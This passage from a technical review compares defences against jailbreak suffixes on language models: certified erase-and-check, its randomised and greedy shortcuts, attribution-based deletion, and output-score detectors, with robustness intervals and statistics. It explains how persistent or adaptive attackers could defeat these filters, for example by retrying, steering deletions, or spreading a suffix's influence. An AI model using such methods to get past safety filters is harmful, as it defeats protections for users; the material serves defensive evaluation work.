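RandEC draws a new sample each time, so an attacker whose prompt is rejected can send it again. *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes this weakness in image classifiers. A randomised defence that withstands one attempt with probability *p* withstands *N* independent attempts with probability *p*ᴺ. A deterministic defence, such as full erase-and-check with the DistilBERT filter, always gives the same answer for the same prompt. In the paper's tests on small photographs, randomised smoothing became less robust than a version with fixed noise as the number of attempts increased, even with 100 noisy copies of the image per decision.

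At RandEC's floor, *p* is 0.3. The chance that at least one of three attempts gets through is then

$$1 - 0.3^3 = 97.3\%$$

To guarantee a 90% chance of detecting all three attempts, RandEC would have to check at least 96.5% of the shortened prompts. Since 19 of the 20 is only 95%, it would have to check all 20.

The calculation is less certain for measured detection rates. If RandEC has a 90% chance of catching each attacked prompt, an attacker who tries three times succeeds at least once against 27% of prompts, and one who tries ten times against 65%. But the 90% is an average, and some prompts are easier to catch than others. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) therefore treats an attempt's chance of success as unknown and models it with a Beta distribution, which describes quantities between zero and one. With a Beta(0.1,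 0.9) distribution, the average chance of success is still 10%, but most prompts are either nearly always caught or nearly always missed. Three attempts then succeed at least once against 17% of prompts, and ten against 26%. Developers therefore have to measure the effect of retries by submitting the same prompts repeatedly.

Using the same sample for every request stops simple repetition, but an attacker who knows which six versions RandEC checks can choose a suffix length whose decisive version is not among them, and the floor drops to zero. Lucas and colleagues point out that randomised smoothing likewise loses its certificate if the attacker knows the fixed random choices. Keeping the sample secret doesn't help much, because an attacker who tries three different suffix lengths has a 98.2% chance that at least one of them is uncovered. The developer could instead derive each sample from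 the prompt with a secret key, so that identical prompts always get the same sample, but the attacker could still get a new sample by changing a token of the suffix.

Fixing the random choices may hardly change measured robustness. Lucas and colleagues tested smoothing and found that the fixed and random versions withstood a strong attack about equally well once they used at least five copies per decision. They conclude that the protection came from combining several checks, not from the randomness. RandEC's guarantee, however, depends on the randomness.

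### What GreedyEC and GradEC can still prove

With nine deletions, GreedyEC leaves at least 11 tokens of a 20-token suffix in place, so it never checks the prompt with the whole suffix removed. Its 94% detection rate therefore comes entirely from partial removal. The search first deletes the tokens that do most to hide the request, and the remaining ones are often too few or too weak to make the filter misclassify the prompt.

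Changing part of a machine-made suffix usually defeats attacks on chat models too, but Kumarappan and Mehrotra found that attacks that reword the request tolerate more changes. Partial removal is therefore a reasonable defence against fragile attacks, but it gives no guarantee against those that tolerate more changes.

GreedyEC has a guarantee only for a single added token. Its first iteration scores every version of the prompt with one token missing, and one of those is the plain request. If the filter flags the plain request, GreedyEC rejects the prompt, wherever the extra token was. It has no such guarantee for two or more added tokens. With two, deleting both may reveal the request even though deleting either one alone barely changes the score. GreedyEC may then delete a word of the request instead, and it never puts a deleted word back.

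Running GreedyEC for more iterations can only add detections, because the search continues along the same path, but that path may not lead to the shortened version that would trigger detection. Even if GreedyEC deleted all 35 tokens one by one, it would have scored at most 630 of about 34 billion possible shortened versions. RandEC becomes the full certified method when it checks 100% of the shortened versions, which is why Kumar and colleagues say that only RandEC approaches the certified performance.

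GradEC's guaranteed detection rate is zero even for one added token, because its search may never try deleting that token alone. It checks at most 100 rounded masks. The gradients that guide the search are computed on prompts with partly erased tokens, so a mask that looks promising before rounding may have little effect afterwards. This may explain why GradEC detected fewer attacks than GreedyEC despite taking longer, though Kumar and colleagues did not test the explanation.

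GreedyEC and GradEC also use the filter to choose which tokens to delete, and the attacker's text influences the filter. An adaptive attacker would try to steer the deletions towards the words of the request. Defences that delete tokens according to attribution scores, which estimate how much each token influenced the filter's decision, are open to the same manipulation. RandEC chooses its deletions independently of the text, so the attacker cannot steer them.

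## Single-pass defences and what they leave unproved

Djema, Fouchal and Flauzac (2025), in *Explain-Delete-Defend*, replace the many deletions of erase-and-check with a single deletion guided by attribution scores. They report that this takes two forward passes per prompt and causes only a "bounded drop in worst-case guarantees". That count excludes computing the scores, and the paper contains no proof of a bound.

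### How attribution scores work

Feature ablation, the simplest way to compute attribution scores, deletes one token at a time and records how much the model's output changes. LIME runs the model on many randomly altered copies of the prompt and fits a simple weighted sum to the results, using the weights as scores. The Shapley value, which comes from game theory, averages a token's effect over every order in which one could add the tokens to a neutral background text:

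$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!}\sum_{O}\big[\Delta(\mathrm{Pre}_i(O)\cup\{i\}) - \Delta(\mathrm{Pre}_i(O))\big]$$

Here *n* is the number of tokens, *O* is an ordering of them, and Preᵢ(*O*) is the set of tokens before token *i* in that ordering. Δ(*S*) is the change in the model's output when the tokens in *S* come from the prompt and the rest come from the background text. SHAP is the usual name for tools that estimate these values.

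Feature ablation and Shapley values can disagree sharply. Suppose an attacker adds two tokens, either of which is enough to hide a harmful request. The filter's "safe" score is 1 if at least one is present and 0 if neither is. Deleting either token alone changes nothing, so feature ablation gives each token a score of zero. Shapley values average over all orderings of the tokens, and whichever of the two comes first gets full credit, so each scores one half.

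### One deletion, then one more check

In Method A, Djema and colleagues run the DistilBERT filter from Kumar and colleagues on the whole prompt and score each token by its contribution to the "safe" verdict. They delete a fixed share of the tokens, starting with the highest scores, and run the filter again. If the filter flags the shortened prompt, the defence rejects the original. They reason that the attacker probably added the tokens that make a harmful prompt look safe.

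The tests used AdvBench requests with machine-generated suffixes of up to 20 tokens. Using Shapley values and deleting about 55% of the tokens, Method A detected over 80% of attacked prompts at medium suffix lengths and about 75% at the longest. When it deleted only 15% to 25% of the tokens, detection fell below 40% for suffixes of eight or more tokens. With feature ablation, detection never rose much above 30%.

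The number of tokens deleted explains much of this. In a 35-token prompt with a 20-token suffix, deleting 55% (rounded up) removes 20 tokens, just enough to cover the whole suffix. Deleting 25% removes nine, so at least 11 suffix tokens remain. Djema and colleagues attribute the advantage of Shapley values over feature ablation to their being "gradient-aware", but their estimation formula uses only the filter's outputs, not gradients. The example with two interchangeable tokens suggests a simpler reason, though nobody has tested it on these suffixes.

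The 75% may also be too high. Kumar and colleagues trained and validated the filter on 400 of AdvBench's 520 requests. Djema and colleagues reuse that filter and describe their test set as the full 520, so most of their test requests may have been used to train or validate it. Even so, they concede that RandEC detects more.

Method B has no filter. It computes the scores inside Vicuna-7B, the chat model that writes the answer, and deletes the most influential tokens. Vicuna then answers what is left, and a second language model, Llama 3.3, judges whether the answer fulfils the harmful request. With 20-token suffixes, the rate of harmful answers fell from 100% with no deletion to 20% when Method B deleted 5% of the tokens, and to about 5% when it deleted 20%. The rate stayed between 5% and 13% when it deleted 15% to 45%. If the test used the same 100 requests as the paper's comparison of scoring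 methods, a measured 5% is compatible with a true rate of 1.6% to 11.3%, so the best deletion level between 15% and 45% is uncertain.

Djema and colleagues compare the 5% with a rate of under 1% for erase-and-check. The lower figure, from Kumar and colleagues' detection results, is the share of attacked prompts that the filter missed, not the share that led to harmful answers, and a chat model may refuse a prompt that the filter missed. The suffixes also differed, because Kumar and colleagues optimised theirs against DistilBERT. Nor do the results support Djema and colleagues' suggestion that where a developer applies attribution matters more than which scores she uses, because Method A's 75% is a rate of alarms and Method B's 5% is a rate of harmful answers.

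### Counting the runs

The two forward passes in Method A are the filter's runs before and after the deletion. Between them, the defence has to compute the scores, which takes many more runs. An exact Shapley value for a 35-token prompt requires the output for about 34 billion subsets of tokens, so Djema and colleagues estimate it from random samples, but they don't state how many they used. Each sample takes two runs and gives one estimate for one token.

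| Defence | Filter runs on a 35-token prompt |
|---|---|
| Full erase-and-check, suffixes of up to 10 tokens | 11 |
| Full erase-and-check, suffixes of up to 20 tokens | 21 |
| Method A with feature ablation | 37 |
| Method A with Shapley values, one sample per token | 72 |
| Full erase-and-check, one inserted block of up to 20 tokens | 511 |
| Method A with Shapley values, 100 samples per token | 7,002 |

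A developer can roughly halve the Shapley figures by adding the tokens one after another in the same random order and reusing each run for the next token. Even then, one sample per token takes more computation than the full suffix check and gives a very noisy estimate. Halving the error takes four times as many samples. Wang and Jia (2026), in *EnsembleSHAP*, give 1,000 runs per input as typical for Shapley values and LIME. If time grows in proportion to the number of runs, 1,000 runs of the DistilBERT filter would take up to about four seconds at the speed Kumar and colleagues measured for RandEC. Method B would have to run a seven-billion-parameter model about 1,000 times before it starts to answer.

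Djema and colleagues report no timings for either method, although they describe Method B's added delay as negligible. They recommend Method A for services that need speed and expect attacks of fewer than ten tokens, but the full check for suffixes of that length takes at most ten runs and comes with a proof. The full check takes a lot of computation for inserted or scattered tokens, so Method A could save computation there. However, they tested only suffixes and warn that scattered tokens may defeat Method A.

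A cheaper score does exist. Token Highlighter, a defence summarised in *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (2026), measures how strongly each token pushes the model towards an agreeable opening such as "Sure, I'd like to help you with this":

$$\mathrm{Influence}(x_i) = \big\lVert \nabla_{x_i} \log P_\theta(y \mid x_{1:n}) \big\rVert_2$$

Here *xᵢ* is the embedding of token *i* and *y* is the agreeable sentence. One forward pass and one backward pass (which computes gradients) give the scores for all tokens. Token Highlighter then shrinks the embeddings of the most influential tokens instead of deleting them. A defence of this kind would need only a few passes, but it uses a different score from the one used to produce the results for Methods A and B.

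### How many of the attacker's tokens the scores find

Djema and colleagues chose Shapley values for Method B after measuring how well each kind of score located the suffix. They report that the top 5% of the ranking contained all 20 added tokens on average. This is impossible, because a 16-token request with a 20-token suffix makes a 36-token prompt, and 5% of that is about two tokens.

The paper defines its measure as the share of the 20 added suffix tokens that appear in the top part of the ranking, usually called recall. Recall cannot fall as more of the ranking is included, but the reported figures do fall. For feature ablation, they fall from about 80% at the top 5%. The figures behave like precision, the share of top-ranked tokens that belong to the suffix. If they are precision, the top two tokens nearly always come from the suffix, which is useful but a much weaker result than the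 same figures would be as recall.

Read this way, the ranking gets considerably worse further down. Djema and colleagues report that the figure for Shapley values stays above 70% until half the prompt is included. At that point, the top 18 of the prompt's 36 tokens would include about 13 of the 20 suffix tokens and miss about seven. A random ranking would reach 56% (20 of 36).

Method B's best setting deletes about seven tokens, so at least 13 of the 20 suffix tokens stay in the prompt. Its low rate of harmful answers therefore comes from breaking the suffix, as with GreedyEC, and the SmoothLLM results showed that machine-made suffixes break easily. Deleting seven tokens at random would remove about four from the suffix, which might stop many attacks. Djema and colleagues did not compare Method B with random deletion, so it is unclear how much the Shapley values contributed.

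### Where the proof breaks

The certificate of erase-and-check holds because the original request, *P*, is always among the versions it checks. Method A checks only the whole prompt and one shortened version. The proof would carry over only if that shortened version equalled *P*, which means the deletion would have to remove every added token and nothing else. If one added token remains, or one word of the request is missing, the filter classifies a different text, and its result on *P* does not guarantee its result on that text.

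Deleting a fixed share of tokens rarely removes the right number. For a 15-token request, deleting 55% of the prompt (rounded up) matches the number of tokens the attacker added only if the suffix is 19 or 20 tokens long. With a ten-token suffix, Method A deletes 14 tokens, at least four of which belong to the request. With a 30-token suffix, it deletes 25, so some of the suffix always remains. Perfect scores would not solve this, because the attacker chooses the suffix length.

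Even when the number of tokens removed is right, the scores must also identify the right ones. There are about 3.2 billion ways to remove 20 tokens from 35, and only one is certain to leave the original request. Djema and colleagues point out that more samples would make the Shapley estimates more accurate, but even an exact Shapley value only measures a token's influence on the filter's output, and no theorem links high influence to having been added by an attacker.

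The attacker can also manipulate the scores, as with GreedyEC. Wang and Jia describe attacks that change a model's prediction while the altered words keep a low attribution score. *Localize and Neutralize* (2026), which covers attacks hidden in images, identifies a related weakness in scores based on the first word of the answer. If the harmful answer starts with the same word as the normal one, the gradient for that word carries little information about the attack.

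Wang and Jia prove that their attribution method resists attacks that preserve the explanation. The method applies to defences that already run a model on many random subsets of the input and take a majority vote. It scores each word by how often the subsets containing it produce the final verdict. Reusing these runs adds only about 0.03 seconds, but the guarantee still depends on the many runs that a single-pass defence is meant to avoid.

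Method A's guaranteed minimum accuracy is therefore zero once the attacker adds a single token. With no added tokens, it equals the filter's own accuracy if the defence rejects prompts that the filter flags on the first run. Djema and colleagues don't make clear whether Method A does this. If it doesn't, deleting 55% of an unattacked 15-token request leaves the filter only six tokens to judge.

The developer could recover a little of the proof without extra computation. Feature ablation already runs the filter on every version of the prompt with one token missing, but Method A uses only the scores, not the verdicts. If the defence rejected a prompt whenever one of those versions triggered the filter, it would have the same guarantee against a single added token as GreedyEC. Djema and colleagues suggest that future work combine their deletion with a small RandEC sample. All of that design's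 guarantee against longer suffixes would come from RandEC.

Method B also has a guaranteed floor of zero, and it has no filter whose accuracy could serve as a starting point. Djema and colleagues nevertheless describe an "end-to-end" certificate "limited only by the fidelity of the explainer", meaning the scoring method. They prove nothing about that fidelity, and the judge's verdicts on a sample of answers are measurements that don't provide a certificate.

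### Safe prompts and adaptive attacks

Djema and colleagues tested neither method on safe prompts. This is a serious omission for Method A, which deletes the words that most support a "safe" verdict. In an innocent question about killing weeds, those words may be the ones about gardening. GreedyEC had a low false-alarm rate with the same filter, but it deleted at most nine tokens, one at a time, so that result may not carry over.

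Method B changes every prompt because it has no step that decides whether an attack is present. It could delete the word "Peru" from a question about the capital of Peru. Llama 3.3 classified nonsensical, irrelevant and empty answers as "not harmful", so part of the fall from 100% to 5% may come from prompts that no longer made sense. Making a dangerous request unintelligible does no harm, but the same deletions would spoil answers to ordinary users, and the paper doesn't measure how often this happens.

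The evaluation also did not include an adaptive attack. The suffixes targeted a model without the deletion step, so the measured rates are for attackers who don't know about the defence. An attacker who knew about it could look for suffixes whose influence is spread over many tokens.

### Single-Pass Detection

In *Single-pass Detection of Jailbreaking Input in Large Language Models*, Candogan, Wu and colleagues (2025) avoid deletion and instead look for signs of an attack in the chat model's own output scores. They noticed that a model answering an ordinary prompt usually has one or two likely candidates for its first token, whereas after a successful attack the probability is spread over more candidates.

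The detector takes the 50 highest-scoring tokens at each of the first five positions of the answer and converts their scores into negative log probabilities, which gives 250 numbers per prompt. A support vector machine, a standard classifier that learns a boundary between two groups, then uses these numbers to label the prompt as attacked or ordinary. Using more positions or tokens brought little further improvement.

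Candogan and colleagues trained the classifier for Llama 2 on 200 successful attacks and 400 safe prompts, and the one for Vicuna-13B on 590 attacks and 400 safe prompts. Each test set contained 2,400 safe prompts, plus 1,100 attacks for Llama 2 and 875 for Vicuna.

| Measure | Llama 2 | Vicuna-13B |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-made suffixes detected | 99.75% | 99% |
| Readable text evolved by an algorithm detected | 100% | 95.75% |
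| Requests rewritten by another model detected | not tested | 79.3% |
| Persuasive rewordings detected | not tested | 84% |
| Ordinary instructions wrongly flagged | 0.25% | 12.5% |
| Factual questions wrongly flagged | 0% | 11.65% |
| Time per prompt | 0.23 s | 0.36 s |

The high false-alarm rate with Vicuna matters a great deal when attacks are rare. If 100 of 10,000 prompts are attacks, the detector would catch about 94 and wrongly flag about 1,170 safe prompts.

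Strictly, the five positions take five forward passes, because each new token of the answer depends on the tokens before it. But the model has to produce those tokens anyway to answer a safe prompt, so the check adds almost no computation. Candogan and colleagues report that their method is about 80 times as fast as SmoothLLM. That comparison somewhat favours their method, because SmoothLLM's time includes writing complete answers, while a user whose prompt passes Single-Pass Detection still has to wait for the rest of the answer.

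For commercial models that return only the five highest scores at each position, the detector used 25 positions. It caught 87% of attacks on GPT-3.5, 85% on GPT-4 and 91% on GPT-4o-mini, and wrongly flagged between 9.5% and 13.3% of safe prompts. The GPT-4 detection rate is based on only 40 attacks.

The test may also have been easier than it looks. Candogan and colleagues kept test prompts separate from training prompts, but they built their 2,042 suffix attacks from only 551 different suffixes, so a random split can put the same suffix in both sets, attached to different requests. *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes* (2026) gives Single-Pass Detection an F1 score of 0.78 on a different set of attacks on Llama 2 (F1 accounts for both missed attacks and false alarms). Candogan and colleagues had reported 0.99 for that model. On the attack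 data they released, the 2026 paper reports 0.90. That paper presents a competing detector, and it describes the comparison as supporting evidence, not a head-to-head test.

The Vicuna classifier's performance depends heavily on having seen similar attacks in training. Candogan and colleagues trained it on one kind of attack at a time and tested it on the others.

| Trained only on | Suffixes detected | Evolved text detected | Rewritten requests detected | Persuasive rewordings detected |
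|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suffixes | 98% | 0% | 5.3% | 36% |
| Evolved text | 0% | 98.5% | 0% | 2.5% |
| Rewritten requests | 34% | 13.3% | 82.7% | 84% |

Candogan and colleagues consider the need to retrain the detector for new attacks a minor drawback because retraining takes only seconds. But the developer first has to obtain examples of the new attack, and until then the detection rate may be close to zero. The detector can also mistake unfamiliar safe prompts for attacks. With Vicuna, it flagged 67.6% of programming prompts until Candogan and colleagues added 200 such prompts to its training data, which lowered the rate to 8.6%. With Llama 2, it flagged only 0.2% even without the added prompts.

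Some of the lost accuracy can be recovered from the same forward pass. When Candogan and colleagues used the model's final internal values instead of its output scores, false alarms with Vicuna fell to 0.25% on ordinary instructions and to zero on factual questions. Detection of rewritten requests rose to 91%, but detection of persuasive rewordings fell to 64%. This version needs access to the model's internals.

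Such a detector's performance also depends on where in the prompt it reads the internal values. *Before the Last Token* (2026) examines classifiers that read them at the last token of the prompt. For Llama-3.1-8B, such a classifier missed 250 attacked prompts, 87 of which still contained the original harmful request word for word. At those words, its peak score averaged 0.998 out of 1, compared with 0.174 at the last token. Reading every position would add no forward passes, but it would give the classifier more chances to raise a false alarm.

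Candogan and colleagues ran one small test of an adaptive attack on Llama 2. The attack tried to obtain a harmful answer while keeping the output scores close to the average for safe prompts. It never succeeded within 500 steps, whereas the ordinary attack usually needed 20 to 300. They suggest that meeting both aims may be impossible.

The test made the attacker's task harder than necessary by requiring attacks to resemble the average safe prompt, when they only have to get past the classifier. On the measure used, safe prompts were between 0.03 and 0.62 from that average, and ordinary attacks were well within the same range, between 0.2 and 0.5. The classifier must therefore have been separating the two by some other difference in the scores. An informative test would attack the classifier's decision directly and include Vicuna, where the detector is weaker.

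Single-Pass Detection has no certificate. Proving one would require a limit on how far a given number of added tokens can move the 250 numbers, which Candogan and colleagues do not derive. The method also lacks the starting point that erase-and-check has, because they trained the classifier to recognise successful attacks rather than harmful requests as such. If someone sends a harmful request in plain form, the service depends on the chat model to refuse it.

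## Measuring how much worst-case robustness is lost

The detection rates for RandEC, GreedyEC, GradEC and Method A came from particular attacks, so they don't directly measure how much worst-case robustness each shortcut loses. Measuring that loss exactly would require finding the best allowed attack on every prompt. A developer can still bound each shortcut's worst-case robustness, using a proof for the lower bound and an attack for the upper bound.

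### The procedure

1. Fix one threat model, one filter and one set of harmful prompts, and use them for every defence.
2. Compute the guaranteed floor of each defence.
3. Run the strongest adaptive attack available against the complete defence, and record the share of prompts that it still catches.
4. Report the interval from the floor to the attack result, together with the share of safe prompts rejected and the cost per prompt.

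The true worst-case detection rate lies between the certified floor and the rate measured under the tester's attack. No allowed attack can push detection below the floor, and the strongest allowed attack lowers detection at least as much as the one the tester ran.

The attack has to stay within the threat model. If the proof covers 20 added tokens and the tester adds 25, detection may drop below the floor without contradicting the proof. For a randomised defence, the threat model also has to include the number of attempts the attacker gets. RandEC's floor is 30% for catching a single attempt, but 2.7% for catching all three if the attacker tries three times.

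A threat model that allows up to 20 added tokens also allows every shorter addition. Chen and colleagues give the example of a defence that always deletes the last two tokens. It recovers the request perfectly if the attacker adds exactly two tokens, but not if they add only one. The worst-case guarantee is therefore the lowest guarantee over all permitted lengths.

The tester should combine attack results in the same way, counting a prompt as caught only if the defence withstood every attack on that prompt. Chen and colleagues tested a filter for improbable text on Vicuna-7B, using six attacks that were not adapted to the filter. It held in 24% to 98% of cases depending on the attack, and in 68% on average. An attacker who can try all six succeeds on at least 76% of the prompts, so the figure to report is at most 24%.

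### Intervals for suffixes of up to 20 tokens

The table gives the intervals for defences that use the DistilBERT filter. The results for Method A come from Djema and colleagues and the rest from Kumar and colleagues. The run counts are for a 15-token request with a 20-token suffix.

| Defence | Guaranteed floor | Detected under attack | Safe prompts rejected | Filter runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
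| Filter alone | 0% | 0% | 0% | 1 |
| Erase-and-check | 100% | 100% | about 2% | 21 |
| RandEC, 30% of shortened versions | 30% | about 90% | at most about 2% | 7 |
| GreedyEC, 9 iterations | 0% | 94% | under 4% | up to 280 |
| GradEC, 100 iterations | 0% | 76% | not reported | about 200, plus 100 gradient computations |
| Method A, Shapley values, 55% deleted | 0% | about 75% | not reported | at least 72 |

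Erase-and-check's floor is already 100% on the test set, so the developer doesn't need to run an attack to find the upper end of its interval. With the Llama 2 filter, however, the floor is 92%, and the developer would have to measure the upper end. It could be above 92% because the filter may miss a full request but flag a shortened version of it.

The loss follows from two such intervals. Let *W* be the worst-case detection rate, *L* the floor and *U* the attack result, with the subscript *c* for the certified defence and *s* for the shortcut. Then

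$$L_c - U_s \;\le\; W_c - W_s \;\le\; U_c - L_s$$

RandEC loses between about 10 and 70 percentage points of worst-case robustness compared with erase-and-check. GreedyEC loses between 6 and 100 points, GradEC between 24 and 100, and Method A between about 25 and 100. Attacks have already demonstrated losses as large as the lower figures, and nobody has ruled out losses as large as the upper ones.

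The demonstrated losses are probably smaller than the true losses. Kumar and colleagues built their suffixes to defeat the filter alone, and nobody has published an attack aimed at any of the four shortcuts as a whole. The existing results are still valid upper limits on worst-case robustness, as any allowed attack's would be, but an adaptive attack would probably lower those limits.

For RandEC, a tester can at least remove the noise that the random sample adds to the measurement. She runs the filter on the whole attacked prompt and on all 20 shortened versions. If the filter flags the whole prompt, RandEC always catches it. Otherwise, the number *f* of flagged versions gives the exact chance that a sample of six catches it:

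$$1 - \binom{20-f}{6} \Big/ \binom{20}{6}$$

Averaging this over the prompts gives RandEC's detection rate under that attack without sampling. The individual values also show which prompts are close to the 30% floor, which pass/fail results would not show.

### What a wide interval means

GreedyEC's interval is 94 points wide because nobody knows much about its worst case. A true worst-case rate of either 85% or 5% would fit everything published so far. The lower end is zero because no one has a proof for suffixes of two or more tokens, so it is not evidence that an attack exists.

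The filter alone also has a floor of zero, but it caught none of the attacked prompts, which proves that its worst case is zero. A developer who compared only the floors would treat it and GreedyEC as equals, even though GreedyEC caught 94% of the attacked prompts.

One defence certainly has a better worst case than another only if its proven floor is higher than the other's detection rate under attack. On this test set, erase-and-check meets this condition against all four shortcuts. RandEC does not meet it against any of the other three, because its floor of 30% is below all their detection rates under attack. An attack that cut GradEC's detection rate to 25% would show that RandEC has the better worst case of the two. Until someone finds such an attack, GradEC's worst case may be better, even though it detected fewer attacks and has no proven floor.

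The midpoints of the intervals (60% for RandEC and 47% for GreedyEC) are a poor basis for comparison because there is no reason to think the true values are more likely to lie there than elsewhere in the intervals. For RandEC, testing every possible one-token suffix in advance could raise the lower bound to 52%. No comparable way to prove a higher lower bound is known for GreedyEC, so for now the more practical way to narrow its interval is to lower the upper bound with a stronger attack.

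### Attack results that are too high

Chen and colleagues show that the upper end can differ greatly between deterministic and randomised defences. The full-access attack that defeated Self-reminder on Llama-3-8B worked almost equally well across four deterministic defences and three chat models. In 11 of the 12 combinations, the defence held for none of the 50 harmful requests, and in the other it held for one (2%). The three randomised defences held for 62% to 88% of requests.

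Chen and colleagues argue that the second set of figures greatly overstates robustness. Outcomes vary randomly between trials, which makes it hard to identify the changes that help the attack, and the attack had not converged after 1,000 steps. They also say that a suffix anyone can write, an instruction not to answer the question, changes a randomised filter's verdict from harmful to safe. This suffix fits within 20 tokens, so the true worst-case robustness could be close to zero.

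The example supports only part of that conclusion. A request that ends with an instruction not to answer is arguably no longer harmful, and an attacker who wants a harmful answer gains nothing by sending it. But if the filter does change its verdict, the automated attack missed a change that would have worked, which is a good reason to doubt the other cases where it found none.

The certificates show that the worst case could be much lower than the attack result. With the Llama-3-8B filter and 25% random replacement, the average certified suffix length was 6.41 tokens. At most 32% of the requests can have a certificate that reaches 20 tokens, since a larger share would push the average above 6.41. The corresponding attack result was 82%, about 50 points higher. The two figures do not form a strict interval, because the certificate used padded prompts and a very low threshold.

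Chen and colleagues argue, however, that the deterministic defences can still be useful against real attackers, who know much less, despite a result of 0% to 2%. An adversarial prompt that works on one copy of a model often fails even on another copy of the same model with different instructions. When the same four defences faced six attacks that took no account of them, they held in at least 80% of cases in 62 of 72 tests. Chen and colleagues think that adjusting the model's instructions and adding a simple detector may be the most effective protection in practice.

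This argument depends on attackers not knowing how the defence works. That may be reasonable for a private service that changes its instructions often, but much less so for a published defence on a model that anyone can download. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) makes the usual assumption in computer security that the attacker knows the design and has ample computing power. Its attacks bypassed 12 published defences, most with a success rate above 90%, although the majority of the defences had originally reported rates near zero. A developer can report robustness against both uninformed and informed attackers, as long as she labels the results and uses only the lower one as the upper end of the worst-case interval.

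Nasr and colleagues caution that their figures may not be comparable across defences, because they followed each original paper's test procedure. The same caution applies to comparing GradEC's 76% with Method A's 75%. Djema and colleagues' test set, unlike Kumar and colleagues', probably includes requests the filter was trained on. The two teams also generated their suffixes separately, and one set may have been stronger. Djema and colleagues copied RandEC's results from the earlier paper instead of running it on their own suffixes, so their comparison with RandEC also combines two experiments.

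### Sampling error

A test on a limited number of prompts can miss rare failures. If a defence misses none of *n* prompts, the highest true miss rate *m* that is still compatible with this at 95% confidence satisfies

$$(1-m)^n = 0.05, \qquad \text{so} \qquad m = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

| Prompts tested, none missed | True miss rate could be as high as |
|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 120 | 2.5% |
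| 520 | 0.6% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

The row for 120 prompts applies to erase-and-check with DistilBERT. The formula that Kumar and colleagues use for their error bars hides this uncertainty. For an accuracy of *a* per cent on *N* prompts, it is

$$\sqrt{\frac{a\,(100-a)}{N-1}}$$

At 100% accuracy this gives a standard error of zero, even for a test of two prompts.

A developer who cares about future requests needs a slightly wider interval than the one in the table. With a 5% chance of error allowed at each end, the interval for erase-and-check is 97.5% to 100%. If RandEC caught 108 of 120 attacked prompts, its interval is about 29% to 94%. The lower end is 30% of 97.5%, because it depends on how often the filter catches plain requests.

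These calculations assume that the prompts are independent draws from the requests the service will receive, which may not be true of AdvBench. Kumar and colleagues print six of its requests as examples, and two of them ask for bomb-making instructions in slightly different words. Near-duplicates make the effective sample smaller than 120, and if one version was in the training set and the other in the test set, the test was also too easy.

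Running a defence repeatedly on the same prompts reduces only the error from the defence's own randomness. Kumar and colleagues ran the Llama 2 filter 60,000 times on requests drawn from the 520 in AdvBench, which measured its average accuracy on those requests to within one percentage point at 99.9% confidence. For new requests of the same type, the uncertainty is still about 2.3 points either way, because AdvBench has only 520 different requests.

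Chen and colleagues derived their low threshold from a similar calculation. If a filter raises no false alarms on 100,000 altered copies, its true false-alarm rate on such copies is below 4.6 × 10⁻⁵ at 99% confidence, and they used that figure as the threshold.

Under Chen and colleagues' attack, the masking defence held in 127 of 150 cases across the three models, and SmoothLLM held in 97. That difference is far too large to be explained by sampling error, but Chen and colleagues warn against concluding that masking is more robust, because they think the difference mainly reflects how much randomness each defence adds. Testing on 15,000 prompts would measure this distortion more precisely but would not remove it, because the problem is in the attack itself.

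### Comparing two defences

A defence can often catch more attacks by rejecting more prompts or running more checks. A fair comparison of two defences therefore uses the same false-alarm rate and the same amount of computation for each.

The DistilBERT filter normally flags a text whose harmful score is higher than its safe score. To equalise the false alarms, the developer can require the harmful score to be higher by a set margin, chosen separately for each defence so that both reject 1% of the same safe prompts. She should then check the 1% rate on safe prompts that she did not use to choose the margins.

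The floors have to be recomputed after this adjustment, because a stricter filter catches fewer plain requests. If the filter's detection of plain requests fell from 100% to 95%, erase-and-check's floor would drop to 95% and RandEC's to 28.5%.

Measuring false alarms takes more safe prompts than most studies use. Erase-and-check's 2% error rate on 120 safe prompts is about two false alarms, and GreedyEC's "under 4%" is at most four, if Kumar and colleagues used the same set. Two in 120 is compatible with a true rate between 0.2% and 5.9%, and four in 120 with 0.9% to 8.3%, so the data do not show which defence raises more false alarms. Estimating a 1% rate to within 0.2 percentage points takes about 9,500 safe prompts. The prompts should also resemble real traffic. Kumar and colleagues had ChatGPT write theirs, and their published examples are plain questions about topics such as solar energy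 and Marie Curie.

Comparing defences at equal computation can reverse their ranking. GreedyEC detected 94% of attacks and RandEC about 90%, but GreedyEC used up to 280 filter runs and RandEC used seven. With a limit of seven runs, GreedyEC cannot complete its first iteration on a 35-token prompt, which takes 36 runs including the check of the whole prompt. It then does no better than the filter alone, which detected none of the attacks. With a limit of 280 runs, the full suffix check is also possible, and it takes only 21 runs and guarantees a detection rate of 100%. GreedyEC is not the better choice against suffixes at either limit.

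The comparison is less one-sided if the attacker may insert a block of up to 20 tokens anywhere. The full check then takes 511 runs, more than a limit of 280 allows. RandEC could check the whole prompt and 279 of the 510 shortened versions, which would give it a floor of about 55%. GreedyEC's floor would still be zero. Kumar and colleagues did not attack either defence with inserted blocks, so neither has a measured upper bound.

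When both defences face the same attacked prompts, the developer should also count the prompts that only one of them caught, because the same two detection rates can be stronger or weaker evidence that one defence is better. Suppose GreedyEC caught 113 of 120 prompts and RandEC caught 108. If GreedyEC caught everything that RandEC did and five more, equally good defences would produce a split at least that uneven about 6% of the time. If they missed entirely different prompts, GreedyEC alone caught 12 and RandEC alone caught seven, and equally good defences would produce a split at least that uneven about 36% of the time.

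### Signs of a bad measurement

Several faults are easy to spot in a paper or a product's documentation:

- The attacks were built for the undefended model, or came from a fixed collection of older prompts. Nasr and colleagues consider both practices misleading. The resulting detection rate is an upper limit on worst-case robustness, and possibly a very loose one.
- There is no result for safe prompts. Without one, a high detection rate may simply mean that the defence rejects or damages a large share of everything it receives.
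- The stated number of passes leaves out part of the work, as with the Shapley values in Method A. A measured time per prompt on named hardware makes such omissions harder to miss.
- An average detection rate appears as a statement about the worst case. Djema and colleagues' claim of a bounded loss, for example, rests on average detection against one kind of attack.
- The headline figure is the best of several settings, chosen on the test prompts themselves. Djema and colleagues tried ten deletion shares for Method A, from 15% to 60%. A developer should choose the setting on one set of prompts and report the result on another.
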